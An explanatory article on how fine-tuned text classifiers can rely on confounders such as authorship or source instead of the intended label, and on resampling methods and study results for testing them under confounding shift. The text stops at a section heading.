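# Testing whether fine-tuned text classifiers still work when the link between label and confounder changes

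## How a classifier can score well on the wrong property

A text classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as real or fake for a news article, genuine or fake for a product review, or human-written or machine-written for an essay. Developers often build classifiers by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model already trained on general text and training it further on examples with known labels. Fine-tuned classifiers often label well over 90% of new examples correctly, but those examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples. If most of the fake articles in a collection come from a handful of websites, a classifier can label most of them correctly by recognising the websites, and nobody will notice the problem until fake articles appear on other websites.

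Researchers check for this by testing on texts in which websites, authors or topics no longer line up with the labels as they did in training. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a widely used language model, to separate reliable from unreliable articles in a large news collection. When they split the articles at random, so that the same sites supplied both training and test articles, RoBERTa reached 96.94% accuracy. When they kept the test sites out of training, it averaged 80.36% over five runs. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 12 points. Still, a much simpler model that used only the words of the headline also fell, from 77.45% to 67.18%, and guessing would have given 50%.

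### What fine-tuning minimises

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains the procedure with BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that learned by filling in missing words. BERT turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers that represents the whole text. The developer adds a classifier head, a small component that multiplies the vector by a table of weights and converts the result into one probability per label. For a news article, the output might be 0.9 for fake and 0.1 for real.

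For each training text, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The program then adjusts the weights in the head, and often some of BERT's own parameters, to lower the average loss over the training texts. This method is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or more simply, plain training.

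The loss is calculated only from the classifier's output probabilities and the labels. Two classifiers that output the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if one responds to false claims in the article and the other to how a particular website formats its image credits.

### Labels, confounders and cells

The label, Y, is what the classifier has to predict. It stands for the intended property, which is the one the developer cares about. In the news example, the intended property is authenticity, meaning whether the article is true (real news) or false (fake news). A confounder, Z, is another property of the text that is correlated with the label in the data. The text's author can be a confounder, and so can its provenance, which is the source it came from, such as a website, a hospital or a crowdsourcing platform.

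Authorship became a practical problem for news classifiers once newsrooms started to use language models too. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, observe that most earlier research either assumed that people wrote all the news or treated all machine-generated news as fake. Under either assumption, some combinations of label and author never appear in the data. Su et al. argue that a detector should judge whether an article is authentic regardless of who or what wrote it, so it has to handle both real and fake articles from both people and machines.

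Suppose a training set has as many real articles as fake ones, and as many human authors as machine authors, but machines wrote most of the fake news:

| | Human author | Machine author | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real news | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Fake news | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each combination of label and confounder is a cell, for example machine-written real news. The joint distribution, p(y,z), is the share of texts in each cell, given here by the four percentages in the body of the table. A set with 25% in every cell would have the same totals but a different joint distribution, and authorship would carry no information about the label. Authorship carries a lot of information in the set above, where 80% of the machine-written articles are fake, compared with 50% of all articles. Matched texts are the human-written real articles and the machine-written fake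 ones, which have the usual pairings of author and label in this training set. They make up 80% of it.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the intended property. Traces of machine authorship would be one here. A classifier may or may not rely on a shortcut that the data makes available. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) therefore distinguishes between an association in the data and a classifier's use of it. Ravuru and Srivastava count an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label when the label's frequency among texts with that attribute differs from its overall frequency, which is the comparison of 80% with 50%. To test whether a classifier uses the attribute, they edit a text to remove it without changing the correct label, and check whether the predicted probability changes. They did this for classifiers trained on MNLI, a dataset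 of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten suspicious surface patterns in the data, nine influenced BERT and only six influenced RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same data.

### Four changes between training and test

An in-distribution test uses new texts produced in the same way as the training texts. They contain the same associations, so a classifier that relies on a shortcut does as well on them as it did in training. An out-of-distribution test uses texts produced by a different process. The process can differ in at least four ways, any of which can lower accuracy.

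The label frequencies may change, which can make measures that focus on one class look much worse even though the classifier has no new fault. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of real articles and 90% of fake ones. If half of the articles are fake, 90% of those it flags are fake. If only a tenth are fake, that figure drops to 50%, because the 10% of real articles it wrongly flags are now as numerous as the fake ones it correctly flags. Overall accuracy is 90% in both cases.

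The kind of text may change, for example to other topics, longer articles, a later year or a newer text generator. A classifier that learned to judge political news may be worse at judging celebrity news even if it doesn't rely on a confounder.

Confounding shift is a change in how often each label occurs at each value of the confounder, written p(y|z). The term comes from Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give a clinical example in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. A classifier has to find mentions of substance abuse in notes from two sites, and in the training data one site has deliberately picked out notes likely to contain them. When that site later sends its ordinary notes, they have the same local style but far fewer of them mention substance abuse, so a classifier that learned to connect the style with the label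 will report too many cases. Tan and colleagues call this provenance shift when the confounder is the source of the text, and they stress that it requires no change in the overall frequency of the labels or of the sources. In the news table, one could move articles between cells until only 20% of the machine-written ones are fake and leave every total at 50%. This case is the cleanest to study because, if the overall share of fake news also changes, then either the mix of authors or the share of fakes within some group of authors has changed, and it takes extra work to tell what made the classifier less accurate.

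Finally, the label may mean different things in different datasets. Some news datasets take labels from fact-checkers who looked at the individual article. Others, including the one in the RoBERTa experiment above, give every article the rating of the outlet that published it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a Daily Mail report on a lawsuit against the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report is reliable and resembles what highly rated outlets published on the same date, but it is labeled unreliable because the Daily Mail has a low rating. The same text would be labeled reliable in a dataset with article-level labels, so a classifier that sees only the text cannot be right in both datasets.

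In many papers, "label shift" means that the label frequencies change. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey that classifies tests of this kind, instead uses the term to mean that the correct label for a given text changes. It is therefore worth checking each paper's definition before comparing results.

### Why a new dataset changes several things at once

The easiest out-of-distribution test is to train on one public dataset and test on another, but this usually mixes the four changes. In an example from the survey just mentioned, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. Moving from one product to the other changes both the kind of text and the correct label for the same words.

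Even a new split of a single dataset can change the label frequencies enough to lower a classifier's score. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audits a popular fake-news corpus in which all 21,417 real articles come from one newswire and all 23,481 fake articles come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so an article's source fully determines its label. Verma trained a simple word-based classifier on some topics and tested it on others. The F1 score, which combines the share of articles classified as fake that really are fake with the share of fake articles the classifier catches, fell from 0.99 on a random split to 0.81 on the topic split. The share of fake articles in the test set also fell, from 46% to 12%. When Verma restored the original share by removing real articles at random, F1 rose to 0.94. Most of the drop therefore reflects the change in label frequencies.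 The rest reflects topic and publisher together, because the topic categories in this corpus also track the section or publication an article came from.

Verma's test on a second dataset, LIAR, changes even more. LIAR consists of political statements that average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles in the first corpus, and its labels come from fact-checks of each statement. Three classifiers trained on the news corpus ranked the LIAR statements barely better than chance, with scores between 0.54 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Verma calls this the decisive test. The result is strong evidence that the classifiers had learned no general way of recognising falsehood, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from dependence on publisher style, because the length, genre and labelling method of the texts also changed.

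A classifier's score can also fall on a new dataset because that dataset is harder, even if the classifier hasn't learned the quirks of its training data. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tests detectors of machine-written text on two benchmarks, PAN CLEF and COLING. A detector trained on PAN CLEF scored an F1 of 96.94 (out of 100) there but 67.23 on COLING. Detectors trained on COLING scored between 78.05 and 82.84 on PAN CLEF, about as well as on COLING itself and sometimes slightly better. COLING seems to be the harder benchmark, in which case some of the 30-point fall would have happened to any detector.

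The mixing can also arise when datasets are chosen carefully. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that if an unobserved factor influences both the inputs and the label, a change in that factor can alter the frequency of the labels, the inputs themselves, and the relation between inputs and labels at once. A new election campaign could do this to political news, for instance by changing both what people write about and how much of it is false.

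### Accuracy as a weighted average

Isolating the effect of confounding shift requires an assumption about what stays the same, usually the distribution of texts within each cell (each combination of label y and confounder z). Machine-written fake news may become more or less common, for example, but such articles at test resemble those in training. In symbols, p(y,z) changes while p(x|y,z) stays constant, where x is the text. Sun, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, state the assumption in this form and use it to correct a classifier's predictions at test time. Their main application is chest X-rays. The share of men and women who have a disease may differ between two hospitals, while an X-ray of a man with the disease looks much the same in both.

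Under this assumption the effect on accuracy follows from simple bookkeeping. Take a classifier whose training is over, so that it always gives the same output for the same text. Its cell accuracy, a(y,z), is the share of texts in one cell that it gets right. This number depends on two things: the classifier, and which texts occur in the cell. Neither changes. To find the accuracy on a whole test set, multiply the accuracy in each cell by the share of the test set that falls in that cell, and add up the results:

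accuracy = sum over all cells of p(y,z) × a(y,z)

For new texts with the proportions in the table, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on the four groups. The weights are 0.4 each for human-written real news and machine-written fake news, and 0.1 each for machine-written real news and human-written fake news. Confounding shift changes only these weights.

A classifier that does equally well in every cell has the same accuracy whatever the joint distribution. One that does well in the matched cells and badly in the others loses accuracy as the share of texts in the other cells grows. The lowest of the four cell accuracies is also the lowest overall accuracy that reweighting the cells can produce. Papers often report it as worst-group accuracy, though their groups are not always cells of this kind. Someone who has measured all four cell accuracies can calculate the accuracy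 for any other joint distribution without collecting a new test set, since the weights are known or easy to choose.

The assumption holds by design, apart from chance variation, when a researcher draws both training and test texts at random from the same four pools. It is much less safe across datasets. If the machine-written test articles come from a newer language model, or the fake ones cover health instead of politics, the texts within the cells differ and the cell accuracies can change. The formula also applies to only one fixed classifier at a time, because retraining on different proportions produces a new classifier with its own cell accuracies.

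### An example with two cues

This example uses the training set in the table, in which 80% of the texts are matched, and assumes that a classifier can pick up only two cues from an article. In every cell, the authenticity cue (real or fake) is right 70% of the time, the authorship cue (human or machine) is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The numbers are invented, but it is plausible that the authorship cue would be more reliable, since Su and colleagues regard the factuality of an article as inherently harder to model than its source.

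A classifier that follows the authenticity cue is right 70% of the time. One that follows the authorship cue calls an article fake if the cue points to a machine and real if it points to a human. It is right about the label in two situations: the article is matched and the cue is correct, or the article is mismatched and the cue is wrong, so that the two errors cancel. The accuracy is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77

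Authorship wins, 0.77 to 0.70.

Combining the authorship and authenticity cues gives an accuracy of 0.77, the same as using authorship alone. Because the cues are independent once the label is known, the best way to combine them is to add their evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a cue is right about the label to the probability that it is wrong. The authorship cue contributes log(0.77/0.23), or 1.21, towards the label it favours, and the authenticity cue contributes log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. Authorship therefore outweighs authenticity whenever they disagree, so the best combination gives every article the same label as authorship alone.

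The authenticity cue still affects the best classifier's probabilities, but it never changes a decision. The classifier gives the label that authorship favours a probability of about 0.89 when the two cues agree and only 0.59 when they disagree.

Now let the link reverse, so that only 20% of test texts are matched. Half of the articles are still fake and half still have machine authors. The texts within each cell are the same as before, and so are the cell accuracies of the authorship rule: 0.95 in the two matched cells and 0.05 in the two mismatched ones. But the weights have swapped:

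0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.23

This is far worse than guessing. Tan and colleagues describe this type of prediction as two steps. The classifier first infers the confounder from the text, then infers the label from how common that label was in training at that value of the confounder. In the example, the step from text to author is still 95% accurate, but the accuracy of the step from author to label has fallen from 80% to 20%.

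When a share m of the test texts is matched, the authorship rule has an accuracy of 0.05 + 0.90 × m, while the authenticity rule stays at 0.70. At m = 50%, the authorship rule's accuracy is 0.50, no better than chance. The two rules are equally accurate when m is about 72%, and above that the authorship rule is more accurate. An in-distribution test has m = 80%, so a developer who compared the two rules on it would choose the authorship rule.

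If half the training texts had been matched, the authorship cue would have been right half of the time, its log-odds would have been zero, and the best combination would have given it no weight. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) proves more generally, for its causal model of the data, that if label and shortcut are independent, the best predictor uses only the part of the input that the shortcut does not affect. A stronger authenticity cue would also outweigh authorship in this training set if it were right more than 77% of the time. If 95% of the training texts were matched, though, the authorship rule would score about 0.905, and the authenticity cue would have to beat that. More training texts of the same kind would not by themselves change the ranking, since they would only make the estimates of 0.77 for authorship and 0.70 for authenticity more precise.

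Plain training can rely on a shortcut even when the shortcut doesn't predict the label better than the intended feature does. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) covers tasks in which the intended feature determines the label perfectly, such as sorting pictures of birds where the bird's body settles the answer. The best predictor for the training data doesn't need the shortcut, but models trained by gradient descent to minimise cross-entropy still rely on it. This has to do with how training searches for a solution, which the example leaves out. The example also doesn't establish that a real news classifier follows authorship, because its accuracies are made up. It shows only that when a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended property does, low training error is no reason to prefer the intended property. This matches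 Verma's remark that a learner minimising average training error "has no incentive" to prefer truth over provenance.

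## Building training and test sets with a known link between label and confounder

Researchers can use the accuracy formula to calculate what happens when the link between label and confounder changes. To measure what happens to a real classifier, they need training and test sets that have known cell shares and otherwise differ as little as possible. There are five main ways to get such sets.

| Design | What differs between training and test | What a fall in accuracy shows | Main weakness |
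|---|---|---|---|
| Resample pooled data | Cell shares only | Damage from the changed link | Needs texts in all four cells and discards many |
| Train on two cells, test on the other two | Cell shares, from all matched to none matched | Which property the classifier follows when both fit the training labels | Tells little about weaker links |
| Vary a mixing proportion | One share, in steps | How strong the link has to be before it does harm | Overall totals may change too |
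| Collect new data for every cell | Whatever the researcher chooses | Damage from the link, with fewer hidden differences between cells | Cost, and texts written to order |
| Train on one dataset, test on another | Possibly everything | Whether the classifier works on that other dataset | Leaves the cause open |

### What each design can establish

Resampling uses existing texts. A researcher pools them, sorts them into the four label-confounder cells, and draws a training set and a test set with different shares from each cell. Both sets come from the same cells, so a fall in accuracy comes from the changed link. The method doesn't show which feature of the confounder caused the fall. If the machine-written articles in the pool are also shorter than the human-written ones, resampling changes the link between length and label too, so a classifier that relied on length would also lose accuracy.

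Resampling also fails when a cell is empty. In the fake-news corpus that Verma audited, no source supplied both real and fake articles, so resampling cannot break the link between source and label. Researchers can fill such gaps by collecting new data. For product reviews, they could ask each person to write one truthful and one deceptive review, on the same website and about similar products, so that neither the writer nor the website predicts the label. This gives more control than resampling, but the dataset will usually be smaller, and reviews people write on request may differ from those real deceivers post.

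Training on only two cells makes the link between label and confounder perfect. If the training set has only human-written real news and machine-written fake news, authorship and authenticity predict the labels equally well, and adding more such articles won't help the classifier learn which property the developer intended. On the two remaining cells, a classifier that relies on authenticity is mostly right, while one that relies on authorship is mostly wrong. The design is therefore useful for studying which of two properties a model learns more readily. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, since the classifier may have used a mixture of both properties or learned neither. Testing it on new texts from the training cells helps distinguish these cases. The design also exaggerates the problem for most real collections, which contain at least some texts from the other two cells for the classifier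 to learn from.

Researchers can set the link anywhere between weak and perfect by varying a mixing proportion, as Su and colleagues do when they change how much of the news in training is machine-written. This can also change the overall proportions in the dataset. Suppose half of the articles are fake and people wrote all the real ones. Replacing the human-written fakes with machine-written ones, a tenth at a time, strengthens the link between author and label, but it also raises the machine-written share of the whole set from 0% to 50%.

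Training on one dataset and testing on another comes closest to deploying a classifier somewhere new, but it mixes changes that the other designs try to separate. WILDS, a collection of benchmark datasets, distinguishes two such situations. The test data may come from domains that were absent in training, such as satellite images of a new region, or from familiar domains in new proportions. Neither has to change the link between label and confounder. For example, a test set can contain more notes from one hospital than the training set did while the share of positive notes at each hospital stays the same.

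### Resampling step by step

Suppose a pool has 1,250 news articles in each cell. The researcher wants a training set with the link from the earlier table, where 20% of human-written and 80% of machine-written articles are fake, and test sets with other links.

1. Split the pool before doing anything else, for example into 1,000 articles per cell for training and 250 for testing. Keep everything by one person on the same side.
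2. Choose P(Y|Z) for training, here a fake share of 0.2 among human-written articles and 0.8 among machine-written ones.
3. Choose several values of P(Y|Z) for testing. Include the training values, their reverse (0.8 and 0.2), and 0.5 for both.
4. Give every set the same totals, here half fake and half machine-written.
5. Give all training sets the same size, and do the same for all test sets.
6. Draw the texts at random without replacement, train the classifier, and score it on every test set.
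7. Repeat with new random seeds, then repeat everything with the training link reversed.

The number of texts to draw from a cell is N × P(Z=z) × P(Y=y|Z=z), where N is the size of the set. A training set of 2,000 articles therefore needs 800 from each matched cell and 200 from each mismatched one. Tuning settings such as the learning rate also requires a validation set. This set should have the same link between label and confounder as the training set, because a developer who doesn't expect the link to change would only have data with that link to tune on.

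If notes about one patient are in both the training and test sets, the classifier can recognise the patient and repeat the label it learned. This raises test accuracy regardless of how the label and confounder are linked. Keeping all of a person's texts in the same set prevents this. DeconDTN-Toolkit, which Tan and colleagues built to test classifiers when this link changes, does so automatically.

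The stronger the link, the fewer texts can be drawn from the same pool. With 1,000 texts per cell, the largest balanced set has 4,000 texts, but the largest set with rates of 0.2 and 0.8 has only 2,500. If a researcher always drew as many texts as possible, classifiers trained on strong links would get less data and would make some errors for that reason. Many texts can go unused when the pool is uneven. Tan and colleagues could use 2,162 of 4,405 notes from one clinical dataset and only 1,697 of 16,282 from another.

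Ding (2024), in *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift*, gives an example in which the totals are not fixed. Two hospitals swap their rates of positive texts between training and test: hospital A goes from 10% to 50% and hospital B from 50% to 10%. Hospital A also grows from 25% of the texts to 60%, and the overall share of positive texts falls from 40% to 34%. If a classifier did worse on this test set, the cause could be the reversed link, the change in the hospitals' shares, or the change in the overall share of positive texts. Ding still offers a version of the procedure without fixed totals, because fixing them limits how extreme a shift the pool can supply and because real deployments rarely keep every source at the same share. The choice depends on whether the aim is to isolate the effect of the link or to imitate a particular deployment.

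Small cells make the results noisy. In a test set of 500 texts, a cell with a 10% share has only 50. If the classifier's true accuracy there is 80%, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by 11 points in either direction. With 125 texts in every cell, the margin is about 7 points. It is therefore often better to measure accuracy in each of the four cells on a balanced test set, then calculate the accuracy for other links by averaging the four values, weighted by each cell's share under that link. This method does not work directly for scores based on ranking.

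### Alpha, a scale for the link

Ding and Tan and colleagues express the strength of the link as a single number, based on the ratio between the rates of positive texts (those with Y=1) at the two values of the confounder:

log α = log [ P(Y=1|Z=1) / P(Y=1|Z=0) ]

In the news example, let Y=1 mean fake and Z=1 mean human-written. The training rates are 0.2 and 0.8, so α is 0.25 and its base-10 logarithm is −0.6. Reversing the link gives α = 4 and log α = +0.6. When log α = 0, fake news is equally common among human-written and machine-written articles. With natural logarithms, −0.6 would mean a ratio of about 0.55, a much weaker link. Tan and colleagues give 1:4 as the ratio for their value of −0.6, which fits base 10.

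On a log scale, ratios of 1/4 and 4 are equally far from balance. Ding therefore uses reciprocal test values of α, such as 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8, so that both directions get the same number of tests. Equal steps in α would put almost all of the tests above 1.

Recovering the two rates from α requires the totals. If a share c of the texts has Z=1 and a share k has Y=1, then

P(Y=1|Z=0) = k / (1 − c + cα)

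and the other rate is α times this. With c = k = 0.5 and α = 0.25, the formula gives 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, and the other rate is 0.2.

The totals also affect what a given α means. Rates of 0.05 and 0.2 have the same ratio as 0.2 and 0.8, so log α is −0.6 in both cases. But if half of the texts have Z=1, the correlation between label and confounder is about −0.23 in the first case and −0.6 in the second. Values of α are therefore comparable only between datasets with similar totals. The ratio also works only for two labels and two values of the confounder. When there are more of either, Ding suggests a general measure of the distance between the training and test distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

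### Early measurements on tweets, reviews and speeches

The resampling test goes back to Landeiro and Culotta's *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016). On three tasks, they compared ordinary classifiers with one that corrects for the confounder. In one setting, the correction raised accuracy from 60% to 81%.

Landeiro and Culotta's 2018 paper describes the procedure in more detail. For one task, they collected the tweets of 6,000 users, with equal numbers of men and women from New York and Los Angeles. The label was the city and the confounder was gender. They varied the share of New Yorkers among the men from 10% to 90%, separately for training and test, while keeping each set half male and half from New York. They averaged the results over five random splits for each combination. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word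 a user has used.

When the correlation between city and gender differed by 0.6 or more between training and test, plain logistic regression was about 20 points less accurate than the corrected version. When there was no shift, the corrected version was at most about 2 points behind the best of the other methods. In an in-distribution test, a classifier that was much worse under a large shift would therefore have looked slightly better. Part of the reason for its lower accuracy under shift is that, in training data where 90% of the New Yorkers were men, plain regression gave some weight to words such as "leggings" and "makeup", which indicate gender rather than city.

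The damage was much smaller in a set of film reviews, where the label was positive or negative sentiment and the confounder was whether the film was horror. Landeiro and Culotta attribute this to the small number of horror films in the data. On reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses, changing the link between sentiment and the reviewer's gender had very little effect. The sentiment of these reviews was easy to recognise, and a separate classifier trained to predict the reviewer's gender from the text reached an F1 of only 0.64. A classifier can make little use of a confounder that is hard to predict from the text, so anyone planning a resampling test can first train a classifier to see how well the text predicts the confounder.

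Resampled shifts are artificial, so Landeiro and Culotta also looked for naturally occurring ones. They trained classifiers on tweets by members of the US Congress from late 2013 to predict the author's party, and tested them on other members' tweets from January 2014 to August 2016. The confounder was whether a tweet was about healthcare. The correlation between party and topic changed by as much as 0.4 between training and test. Plain regression had an F1 of 0.785 when the correlation stayed the same and 0.64 when it changed by 0.4.

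Part of that fall may have had other causes. The corrected classifier started from about the same score and also lost about 6 points at the largest shift, where it was around 8 points ahead. Either the correction was incomplete or the tweets had changed in other ways over those years. For comparison, reversing the link from rates of 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.2 changes the correlation by 1.2, three times the largest change in these tweets.

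Complete reversals do occur, though. In the Canadian parliament, the Liberals governed during one of the periods in the data and the Conservatives during a later one. If a classifier is trained on the earlier speeches to tell the parties apart, its training data contains only governing Liberals and opposition Conservatives, while the later speeches come only from opposition Liberals and governing Conservatives. Here an election produced the two-cell design. Landeiro and Culotta started with the earlier speeches and gradually added examples from the later parliament to the training data. With five such examples, a regression trained on a small balanced subset beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points. Plain regression eventually caught up as they added more, up to almost 200. Even under a complete reversal, a modest number of mismatched examples can help a lot, at least for a simple classifier.

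### Clinical notes from two institutions

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) used data in which the link arose from how the texts were collected. Its 4,405 extracts from clinical notes came from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. The label was whether an extract mentioned current or past drug abuse, as 41.1% of the Washington extracts and 19.8% of the MIMIC-III extracts did. Ding and colleagues think the difference probably reflects how the two sites sampled their notes, not how common drug abuse was among their patients.

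They set the training rates at 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC, which makes α 0.4. They used 2,000 training texts and 500 test texts throughout. They then varied the ratio in the test set from 0 to 10 and the share of MIMIC texts from 10% to 90%. The pool had enough notes for 1,287 of the roughly 3,400 combinations, and they ran each one with five random seeds.

Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). To compute it, one ranks the texts by predicted probability and moves a cut-off down the list, recording at each point the share of selected texts that are positive (precision) and the share of all positives that have been selected (recall). A perfect ranking scores 1. For the three MIMIC shares from 30% to 60% that the paper discusses, logistic regression on the words of the notes scored between 0.87 and 0.95, depending on the test ratio. The loss across test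 ratios was modest. Mentions of drug abuse tend to use recognisable words, so the classifier may have relied less on a shortcut, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

The direction of the shift made a large difference. As more of the positive test notes came from MIMIC, the link seen in training weakened and then reversed, and scores fell. When more came from Washington, the link became stronger than in training, and the plain classifier did slightly better than one corrected for the source. Testing only this second direction would have made relying on the source look harmless.

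A more capable language model didn't clearly solve the problem. In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with vectors from two pretrained models, Sentence-BERT and the much larger Llama 2. They left these models unchanged and trained only a logistic regression on the vectors. They then fitted a straight line to the AUPRC as a function of log α, where a slope of zero would mean that the link had no effect. When 48% of the notes were positive, the absolute slope was 0.044 for Sentence-BERT and 0.024 for Llama 2. But the slopes for Llama 2 were only slightly smaller than those for plain word features, for example 0.013 against 0.016 when 72% of the notes were positive.

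The slope alone can mislead, because a useless classifier can also have a flat line. Ding therefore also reports the scores for the best case, where the test ratio equals the training ratio, and the worst case, where it is the inverse. In one example from the dissertation, the training ratio is 0.2 and the slope is −0.149. The inverse ratio, 5, is about 1.4 units away on the base-10 log scale, so at that slope the score would fall by about 0.21 from the best case to the worst.

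### Fine-tuned BERT after a reversal

In 2026, Tan and colleagues applied the procedure to fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned BERT by plain training at log α = −0.6 and tested it at values from −1 to 1. In every set, each label and each value of the confounder applied to half of the texts. For each dataset, they tried 16 combinations of training settings and chose the one that did best on validation data with the same link between label and confounder as the training data. They then ran that combination with five seeds. Changing the seed also changed which texts they drew.

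They report worst-group accuracy. The groups appear to be the two values of the confounder, such as the two hospitals, rather than the four cells. The table gives the results at log α = +0.6, where the link is the reverse of the one in training. The values after ± are standard deviations.

| Dataset | Label | Confounder | Texts drawn | Worst-group accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | Drug abuse | Institution | 2,162 | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
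| MIMIC-Location | Death in hospital | Route of admission | 1,697 | 0.37 ± 0.06 |
| HateSpeech | Hate speech | Forum posts or synthetic text | 6,996 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench | Death in hospital | Patient's sex | 3,681 | 0.28 ± 0.02 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Fiction or another genre | 62,120 | 0.36 ± 0.05 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Mention of Black people | 8,207 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |

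SHAC is the collection of clinical notes from Washington and MIMIC-III that Ding and colleagues used. In the first three datasets the confounder is the source of the text, and in the others it is another attribute. Three of the scores are well below the 0.50 that guessing would give, so these classifiers must have been using something that pointed to the wrong label after the reversal. A large training set didn't prevent this, as MultiNLI has by far the most texts and one of the lowest scores.

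Tan and colleagues plot the in-distribution scores without giving their values, so the exact drop from the training link to the reversed link isn't known, but the curves show a gap on every dataset. BERT fine-tuned on a balanced subset of the same data scored 0.87, 0.47 and 0.61 on the reversed tests of the first three datasets. Compared with training on balanced data, training on the misleading link lowered the score by 4 points on SHAC, 10 points on each of the other two, and between 21 and 27 points on the last three datasets. Predicting death from early hospital notes is evidently hard even with balanced training data, which partly explains the score of 0.37 on MIMIC-Location.

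Stopping training earlier or later didn't help. Tan and colleagues saved each classifier at ten points during training and measured its accuracy under both the original and the reversed link. In-distribution accuracy was high early on, while accuracy under the reversed link rose slowly or declined. No saved version scored nearly as well on the reversed test as it did in-distribution, so even using the reversed test data to choose a version, which would be unfair, would not have closed the gap.

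The in-distribution score also did not reliably predict which of the five runs would handle the reversal best. This can happen because accuracy is a weighted average over matched and mismatched texts. For example, a classifier that is right on 95% of one group's matched texts and 60% of its mismatched texts has an accuracy of 0.88 when 80% of the texts are matched, and 0.67 when 20% are. Another classifier that is right on all matched texts and 40% of mismatched ones also scores 0.88 in-distribution, but only 0.52 after the reversal. The five runs are limited evidence that the relation is weak in general, because runs with the same settings tend to have similar in-distribution scores, which makes a correlation hard to detect. A comparison of many different models might find a stronger one.

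### Why accuracy falls along a line

Log α itself predicted the scores much better. Tan and colleagues fitted a straight line to worst-group accuracy as a function of the test value of log α, and the line accounted for 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation (R-squared) on the three source datasets.

The paper's appendix suggests that the groups are the sources, since it lists metrics for each source separately and then at the "worst" level. A source's accuracy depends on the link because it averages over that source's positive and negative texts. If the groups were the four cells, the lowest accuracy would be the same at every value of α, apart from chance, because resampling doesn't change how accurate a fixed classifier is within each cell.

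The authorship rule from the earlier example, with an accuracy of 0.95 on matched texts and 0.05 on mismatched ones, shows the difference:

| Test log α | Matched share | Accuracy for each kind of author | Lowest cell accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 91% | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| −0.6 | 80% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| +0.6 | 20% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| +1.0 | 9% | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Raising α increases the share of fakes among human-written articles and lowers it among machine-written ones. Both changes replace matched texts with mismatched ones, so accuracy falls for both kinds of author, and so does the lower of the two accuracies. With equal totals, the matched share is 1/(1 + α). This share is an S-shaped function of log α, but a line fitted to it for log α between −1 and 1 has an R-squared of about 0.99. The linear relation therefore follows from the weighted average for any classifier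 that does better on matched than on mismatched texts. Differences between the five runs and chance variation in the samples can account for the remaining scatter.

Accuracy depends on the share of matched texts and follows a straight line as the test value of α changes. It keeps rising as the test value moves from the training value of −0.6 towards −1, because even more of the texts are matched, although the test link is further from the training link. Tan and colleagues remark that accuracy is generally higher when the test value is close to the training value, but moving away from the training value lowers accuracy only when α increases.

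Tan and colleagues recommend fitting such a line before deployment and then tracking α in the incoming data to estimate how well the classifier is doing. Calculating α requires correct labels for at least a sample of the new texts. The method also assumes that the totals stay at one half, as in the experiments.

The definition of the groups also affects how to read the scores in the table. After the reversal, 80% of the texts in each source are mismatched, so the accuracy for a source is 0.8 times its accuracy on mismatched texts plus 0.2 times its accuracy on matched ones. On MIMIC-Location, accuracy on the worse source was 0.37. If the classifier was at least as accurate on matched texts as on mismatched ones, its accuracy on that source's mismatched texts was between 0.21 and 0.37. The same calculation for SHAC gives between 0.79 and 0.83.

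## Real and fake news when people and machines write both

In fake news detection, the label is authenticity, meaning whether an article is true, and the confounder is whether a person or a machine wrote it. The link between the two changes as newsrooms and producers of fake news start using language models. Su, Cardie and Nakov therefore fine-tuned classifiers on many mixtures of human-written and machine-written news and measured accuracy for each combination of authenticity and authorship.

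Both people and machines can write real or fake news. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of disaster messages on social media, points out that people spread false rumours, while an AI system may repeat an official warning correctly and a disaster victim may use a language model to translate a genuine message. A filter that rejected machine-written messages would block the warning and the victim's message but let the rumours through.

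### The four cells and the training mixtures

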